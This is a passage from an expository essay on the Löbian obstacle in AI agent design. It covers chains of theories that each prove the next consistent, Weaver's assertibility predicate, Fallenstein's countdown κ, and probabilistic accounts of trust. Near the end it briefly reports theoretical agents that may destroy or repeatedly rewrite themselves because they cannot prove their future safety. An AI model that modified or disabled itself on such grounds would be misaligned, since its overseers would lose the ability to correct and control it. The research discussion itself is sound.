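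The construction uses ZFC only for convenience. Fallenstein notes that ψ(n) could instead be the statement that n does not encode a contradiction in T_0 itself. One then needs to believe only that PA, PA + Con(PA) and the further theories built in the same way are all consistent.

### Where the boundary lies

Proof theorists had long known that such a chain exists. Haim Gaifman had asked whether there could be a computable chain of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found the answer, which Łełyk and Walsh state as a two-part theorem. There is a computable chain of *sound* extensions of PA in which each theory proves the next consistent. But if a program can list a chain of consistent theories, PA cannot prove, in one general statement, that every theory in the chain proves the next consistent.

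A short Löbian argument shows why PA cannot prove the general statement. Suppose it does, and let χ now be the sentence "every theory in the chain is inconsistent". If PA proved χ, then every T_n would prove that T_(n+1) is inconsistent. Each T_n also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, so every T_n would be inconsistent and χ would be true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves χ. Since PA is sound, every theory in the chain would therefore be inconsistent.

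In the parable, the young mathematician calls it "obvious by induction" that every advisor has checked the previous one. In a chain of consistent theories, PA can confirm any single link, because that takes only a finite computation, but it cannot confirm all of them at once. If the mathematicians trusted only one another's consistency, the young mathematician would have to give up her induction.

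There is a scale of conditions between consistency and full soundness. A sentence is Π_n if it starts with "for every number", alternates between "there is" and "for every" for up to n quantifiers in total, and ends in a condition that a finite computation can check. A Σ_n sentence is the same except that it starts with "there is". A theory is *n-consistent* if adding a true Π_n sentence never makes it inconsistent, or equivalently, if it proves no false Σ_n sentence. Requiring 1-consistency rules out Herreshoff's theories, because a 1-consistent theory never wrongly proves that a search will succeed. A 2-consistent theory also proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that for every y ...".

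Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, found that a program can list an infinite chain of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the 1-consistency of the next, but that no program can list such a chain for 2-consistency.

In their 1-consistent chain, the theory at position n has an axiom stating that a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ_1 sentence, by a proof with code p, and that p − n rounds of reflection remain. The number of remaining rounds drops by one from each theory to the next. The fragment is sound, so no such p exists and the countdown never ends. Every theory therefore has a false axiom, though none of them proves a false Σ_1 sentence.

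For 2-consistency, Pakhomov and Walsh suppose that such a chain exists and delete T_0 from it. For every remaining theory, there is still a proof in that theory that the next one is 2-consistent. This is a true Π_2 sentence, so T_0 stays consistent when one adds it. T_0 also proves that T_1 is 2-consistent. Together, these two statements imply that a chain of the required kind starts at T_1. So from the assumption that a chain exists, one can prove that the assumption is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that includes the assumption is then inconsistent, and no chain exists. If T_0 were only 1-consistent, it might not stay consistent when one adds a true Π_2 sentence, and the argument would fail.

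The button story leads to the same boundary. Later(n) means that there is a later agent k such that no number encodes a proof of Later(k) in T_k, which makes it a Σ_2 sentence. Line 4 of the button argument thus uses soundness only for Σ_2 sentences, which the 2-consistency of T_(n+1) supplies. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong stated their theorem for full soundness, but their proof also rules out the 2-consistent chains, at least for theories that include PA.

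Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether a 2-consistent chain could exist if no program could list it without an oracle for the halting problem. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) included a question of this kind among its open problems. In December 2025 Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on the form of the list. If the list names a program that enumerates the axioms of T_n for each n, and T_n has to prove the 2-consistency of the theory given by whatever program the list's definition picks out next, then the oracle is not enough, and a 2-consistent chain exists only with a more complex definition. If the list is a relation between positions and axioms, and names no programs, then the oracle is enough. This offers little to a parent agent, which has to write its offspring's code, because a single program can list the whole chain if each agent computes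 the next one's program.

Pakhomov and Walsh also consider theories about sets of numbers as well as numbers, and soundness for sentences of the form "for every set X, ...", where the rest mentions only numbers and X. There is no infinite chain of theories that are sound in this sense and each prove the next one sound, whether or not the chain can be defined. Each theory therefore has an ordinal rank that falls at every link, and for theories above a modest strength the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. For this kind of trust, the rank answers Fallenstein's question in the post about what might decrease along the line of advisors, and it confirms the guess made there in an aside, "I sense ordinals entering the picture".

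Fallenstein's conjecture also fits the theories that mathematicians use in practice. As far as anyone has observed, these can be ordered by strength with no infinite descent, and the known exceptions depend on self-reference or on artificial conditions like ψ(n). Nobody has turned this observation into a theorem, because there is no mathematical definition of a natural theory. An agent's designer can still use an artificial theory, with the drawbacks listed in this table.

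| What each theory proves about the next | Does an infinite chain exist? | Price or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, with sound theories | Trust covers only goals like "never destroy the world"; PA cannot prove that every link holds |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes | In Pakhomov and Walsh's example every theory has a false axiom |
| It is 2-consistent | Not among 2-consistent theories, if a program can list the chain | Łełyk and Walsh's chains need definitions that no program can carry out |
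| Everything it proves in arithmetic is true | Only with unsound theories, if arithmetic can define the chain | In Herreshoff's chain every theory proves that ZF is inconsistent |
| Everything it proves of the form "for every set X, ..." is true | Not among theories sound in this sense | An ordinal falls at every link, so the chain ends |

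## What the proposed fixes achieve

A fix for the Löbian obstacle should let the agent in front of the display use a lemma that an equal has proved, and it should let a parent approve the future actions of an offspring that reasons as the parent does. Weaver's full proposal works well for the first goal but badly for the second, and roughly the reverse is true of Fallenstein's.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

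Weaver thought the layered rule was insufficient because a machine M might prove "A or Prov(A)", where A is the sentence that licenses an action, and still not be allowed to act. Gödel's unprovable sentence G is an example. PA proves that G is equivalent to "PA does not prove G", so "G or Prov(G)" follows by logic. But if PA is sound, it proves neither G nor Prov^n(G) for any n. Someone who believes PA is sound can see that G is true whichever half holds, but M still cannot act.

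M could get from "A or Prov(A)" to Prov(A) if PA proved A → Prov(A). PA proves this implication when A is the claim that some search will succeed, because a successful search can be replayed as a proof, but PA does not prove it for every A.

Weaver gives a similar case with infinitely many parts. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in M's system S. If n encodes no such proof, a finite check proves A(n). If n encodes one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So S proves that, for every n, A(n) is provable. But S cannot prove "for every n, A(n)", because that statement expresses S's own consistency.

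Ignoring the provability predicate when deciding what counts as a licence does not work. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the two mentions of provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Adding a truth predicate does not work either. If the predicate applies to sentences that contain it, a contradiction follows. If it does not, M cannot trust proofs that use the predicate.

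Weaver instead adds a predicate Assert(A), "A is rationally assertible". It means that a perfect justification for A exists, which need not be a derivation in any particular formal system. These are the axioms that matter most here:

- A → Assert(A). Weaver calls this "capture".
- Assert(A → B) → (Assert(A) → Assert(B)).
- Assert(A or B) holds exactly when Assert(A) or Assert(B) does.
- If Assert(A(n)) holds for every n, then so does Assert(for every n, A(n)).

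There is no axiom Assert(A) → A, because it would guarantee that every justification is sound, including those that rely on the axiom itself. A version of the liar paradox, using a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible", shows the problem this would cause.

1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. So L is false.
2. If Assert(L) → L were an axiom, L would not be assertible, since L is false.
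3. But "L is not assertible" is L, so L is true after all.

Without the axiom, the argument stops at line 1 and L is false. The law of excluded middle must also be dropped for sentences that contain Assert, because "L is assertible or it is not" would lead to the conclusion that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Let W be the system S with these additions and one more axiom, which states that all of W's other axioms are assertible. W then proves a single statement that covers every sentence A:

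Prov_W(A) → Assert(A)

The argument goes through a proof in W line by line. The axioms are assertible, and each inference from assertible lines gives another assertible line. Löb's theorem causes no problem here because the statement ends in Assert(A), not A.

The last ingredient is a new rule that Assert(A) licenses any action that A licenses. Suppose a prover that works in W displays A, and M has proved A → safe(X). M infers Prov_W(A), then Assert(A), then Assert(safe(X)), so it may take X. M can also infer Assert(A) from "A or Prov_W(A)".

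This rule permits some actions that W cannot prove safe, so it needs a guarantee. Weaver proves that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, W does not prove A, Assert(A), Assert(Assert(A)), or any longer iteration. Consistency of S is not enough, because if S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", W proves Assert(0 = 1), and the rule then permits M to take any action.

Fallenstein's doubt about the hidden number applies to Asserts as well as to layers of Prov. For Asserts, an upper bound on the number would be enough, because capture lets M add any number of Asserts, but someone has to supply that bound.

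### Letting the other agent act

Weaver says openly that delegation is harder, because a parent must endorse every judgement its offspring might make.

Suppose the offspring takes an action b only after proving b → G in W, where G is the goal. The parent can then prove that Assert(G) will hold whatever the offspring does, but it needs to prove G. If the designer relaxes the rule so that proving b → Assert(G) is enough, the offspring may use the relaxed rule too, and the parent can prove only Assert(Assert(G)). However far the rule is relaxed in this way, the parent's result has one more Assert than the rule requires.

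The simplest fix is to forbid the second agent from acting. It then only proves theorems, and the first agent acts on them by the rule above. For a machine that rewrites itself, Weaver suggests restricting which parts of its code it may change.

For an offspring that does act, he adds infinitely many number symbols κ_1, κ_2, κ_3, ... with the axioms κ_1 = κ_2 + 1, κ_2 = κ_3 + 1 and so on. The first agent must prove that its action leads to G with κ_1 Asserts in front, the second must prove the same with κ_2 Asserts, and each later agent uses the next symbol. The parent's extra Assert raises the offspring's κ_2 Asserts to κ_1, the number the parent needs, and all the agents reason in the same system.

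These axioms are consistent, since any proof uses only finitely many of them and ordinary numbers can satisfy those. But no ordinary numbers satisfy them all, because κ_1 would be a number from which one can count down forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ_1 as some unspecified very large number. He calls the solution nonstandard and thinks the problem, as posed, probably has no standard solution.

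*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) also changes what the agent must prove. It proposes that a program can approve successors of its own kind if it proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. This resembles Weaver's layered licence, applied to a successor instead of a display. The post describes the approach as brittle and traces the idea to a remark a user named Giles made thirteen years earlier.

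Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, rejects the definition of trust that creates the problem. If trusting an agent means proving that its conclusions are true, no agent trusts even itself, yet every agent that acts on its reasoning assumes that reasoning is sound. Rogers places this belief outside the agent's logic and extends it to proofs in the same logic from any source. A commenter replied that an agent with this extra belief can trust agents that use only the logic, but not agents that also hold the belief, including itself. The commenter also could not see how the agent would escape the original theorem if, as Rogers said, its reasoning stays the same. The reply seems right about delegation. Rogers has a point about the display, but a designer still has to turn it into a rule for action, as Weaver did.

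### Fallenstein's countdown

Fallenstein's proposal, parametric polymorphism, appears in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents. It also uses a number κ that nobody specifies, but only one. In outline, T is PA with the symbol κ and, for every sentence A, the axiom

κ > 0 → (Prov_T(A) → A[κ−1])

Here A[κ−1] is A with κ−1 written in place of κ. An agent that uses T may rely on a statement that another agent using T has proved, provided it first replaces κ with κ−1 in that statement.

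T is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so every theorem of T is true. Now suppose every theorem is true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms mean that if T proves A, then A is true with n in place of κ, which we have just supposed. So the theorems are true for n + 1 as well, and by induction for every number. T cannot carry out this argument, because it would have to start from its own soundness at κ = 0.

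Suppose the goal is to keep the world intact, and an agent may act only if T proves that its action does so for the next κ days. The parent acts on day 0 and its offspring on day 1.

1. The offspring acts only if T proves that its action keeps the world intact from day 2 to day κ + 1.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the trust axiom gives the parent the same statement with κ − 1. The world stays intact from day 2 to day κ.
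3. The parent checks for itself that the world will be intact on day 1.
4. So the world stays intact from day 1 to day κ. If κ is 0, there are no days to worry about.

The parent needs line 4 to build an offspring that is sure to act. The offspring can use the same theory T and the same rule to approve its own offspring. The parent proves safety only for κ days, but since the theorems of T are true for every value of κ, the world is in fact safe for any number of days.

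The number κ is a good candidate for the quantity that *Naturalistic trust among AIs* called for. It falls by one whenever an agent relies on an equal, and at 0 no agent may rely on any other. An agent that starts with 1585 layers can have only a limited number of descendants, but with κ nobody has to choose a starting value, so the line of descendants need not end.

The countdown also stops the agents in the button story from waiting forever. Suppose each agent must prove that somebody will press the button within κ days. If κ is greater than 0, today's agent can prove that it is safe to leave the button to tomorrow's agent. If κ is 0, somebody has to press it today. Today's agent cannot rule out that κ is 0, so it is not allowed to wait.

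The July 2015 post *Vingean reflection open problems* reported on a MIRI summer workshop and listed the proposal, by then renamed model polymorphism, among the solutions to both the Löbian obstacle and the button paradox. It added that such an agent trusts an exact copy of itself on only some of its goals, so a goal to be achieved "some day", for instance, has to be changed to one achieved "within κ days". In a 2015 conference paper, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar applied reflection in HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs, to the model polymorphism proposal. Reviewers assessed that paper and two others in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

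### The notebook and the copy

The 2015 post called the existing solutions unsatisfactory, although they solved the standard examples, and offered new problems to show what was wrong with them. In one, an agent that is running out of memory proves a difficult statement X and writes X in a notebook. A week later it needs X again and finds the note. It knows that it must have proved X, so it has Prov(X), but the Löbian obstacle prevents it from concluding X.

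*Vingean reflection open problems* notes that Weaver's layered rule solves this for the purpose of action, since reading from the notebook only adds a layer. Under Fallenstein's axiom, the agent can conclude "if κ > 0, then X", provided X does not mention κ. This is as good as X for planning the next κ days, because κ = 0 leaves no days to plan for. If the agent writes this statement down and later reads it back, it can conclude only "if κ > 1, then X", and must then show that the first day is safe without using X. Each further reading adds another day that the agent must check directly.

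The imitation problem is harder. An agent faces a decision that would take a great deal of computation, and it sees a copy of itself, in a situation that is the same in every relevant respect, take action a. The copy takes only actions that it can prove safe, so the agent could save effort by taking a as well, but neither scheme allows this. With layered licences, the agent does not know how many layers the copy's proof had. With Fallenstein's axiom, the copy has proved that a is safe for κ days, but the agent can conclude only that a is safe for κ − 1 days, and it needs κ. The parent did not have this difficulty because its offspring acted a day later, so the parent needed the offspring's action to be safe for only κ − 1 days.

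A commenter on the post argued that the agent *should* refuse. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tells the agent that it is about to take action a. Because the agent takes only safe actions, it could infer that a is safe and take it, so the prediction would come true whatever a was. The commenter wanted every decision to rest on checking done by some particular version of the agent.

The post's author accepted this and added the condition that the copy must decide on its own instead of imitating another copy, or that the chain of copies must at least end somewhere. Fallenstein demands the same of the line of advisors, but for theorems instead of decisions. The parable justifies caution towards an endless line of copies, but once this condition is met, it no longer justifies refusing a copy's result. These agents still cannot use the result, even when they know that a single copy has checked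 everything.

*Vingean reflection open problems* also describes a problem with an agent's trust in itself. An agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe tomorrow. Agents built on Herreshoff's waterfall avoid this by replacing themselves with slightly different successors, so they want to rewrite their code every time they examine it. An agent that uses Fallenstein's system can leave its code alone. Yudkowsky was not satisfied with this either, because such an agent trusts its future self only because that self is in the future.

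### Probabilities instead of proofs

The commenter on Fallenstein's post who raised the errors of real theorem provers thought that even a tiny chance of error would ruin both the Löbian argument and Weaver's solution, and asked what either had to do with real AI. Fallenstein agreed that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities, but said nobody yet knew how to assign them to logical statements. Fallenstein wrote that the problems might vanish in that setting, but that there was no reason to think this overwhelmingly likely. An agent would also probably still use deductive logic to reason about another agent's source code, and probabilities to allow for errors in the processor running it.

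The commenter was not persuaded. If an agent attaches a probability to every statement it takes from somebody else, its confidence falls with each link in the chain, so confidence is another quantity that decreases along the line of advisors. Eventually somebody needs the statement badly enough to check it and becomes a new authority others can rely on. People seem to manage this way. If each link has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of error, the chance that no link has failed drops to about 37 per cent after a thousand links. The young mathematician has infinitely many links behind her, so she would have no reason left to believe the theorem.

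This deals with passing on theorems, but an agent that judges its own future reasoning by probabilities can still go wrong. According to *Vingean reflection open problems*, a system by Paul Christiano that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities was subject to a probabilistic version of the button paradox. In 2015 it was not known whether the system escaped the Löbian obstacle.

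Demski and colleagues gave a positive result for agents that maximise expected utility. In their definition of trust, which does not mention proof, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different moments. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action that, based on its initial beliefs, it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

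In the simplest version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, so that results depend on what the agent does and not on how its code produces the behaviour. Any plan involving self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has chosen all its responses in advance never has to trust a later decision.

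An agent that chooses one response at a time has to trust its later decisions, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or a red button on two occasions, without remembering its earlier choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, though it would do better if it could rewrite itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such traps do not arise. They also assume that each modification changes only one response and that the agent knows its own decision rule.

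1. Rewriting myself so that I take action c later is worth exactly as much as leaving my code alone and choosing c later.
2. That is worth no more than choosing the best available action later.
3. I expect my later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available action.
4. So rewriting myself gains nothing.

The agent need not know which action it will choose, as Vingean reflection requires. But line 3 serves the same purpose as the soundness schema in the proof-based argument, and it is also an assumption. Demski and colleagues admit that it is a strong one, because the agent must know the value of its later choice, or overestimate it, without knowing what the choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean requirement. The argument also needs probabilities that refer to themselves,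 which they leave to other work. And since trust here means only that the agent does not want to modify the other, the theorem does not establish when an agent should believe a lemma on a display.

Demski and colleagues call all of these results mathematical sketches, and their treatment of the most realistic case, in which agents are uncertain about the results of their own computations, is even less developed. To model this uncertainty, they start from logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem for a theory in which the agent's initial beliefs are the standard for every action. At any finite time, it also covers only finitely many statements, and a statement that lists all of its current beliefs is too long to be one of them. They describe a fix for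 the length problem and conjecture that further conditions will yield a tiling theorem, but they have no proof.

A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that self-modification is a special kind of action that always works. The agent instead assigns every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In *Understanding trust project update*, from early 2026, Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement. *Abram Demski*, MATS's description of the research he supervises in its mentoring programme, says that the question of how one agent can trust another still involves "fundamental unknowns".
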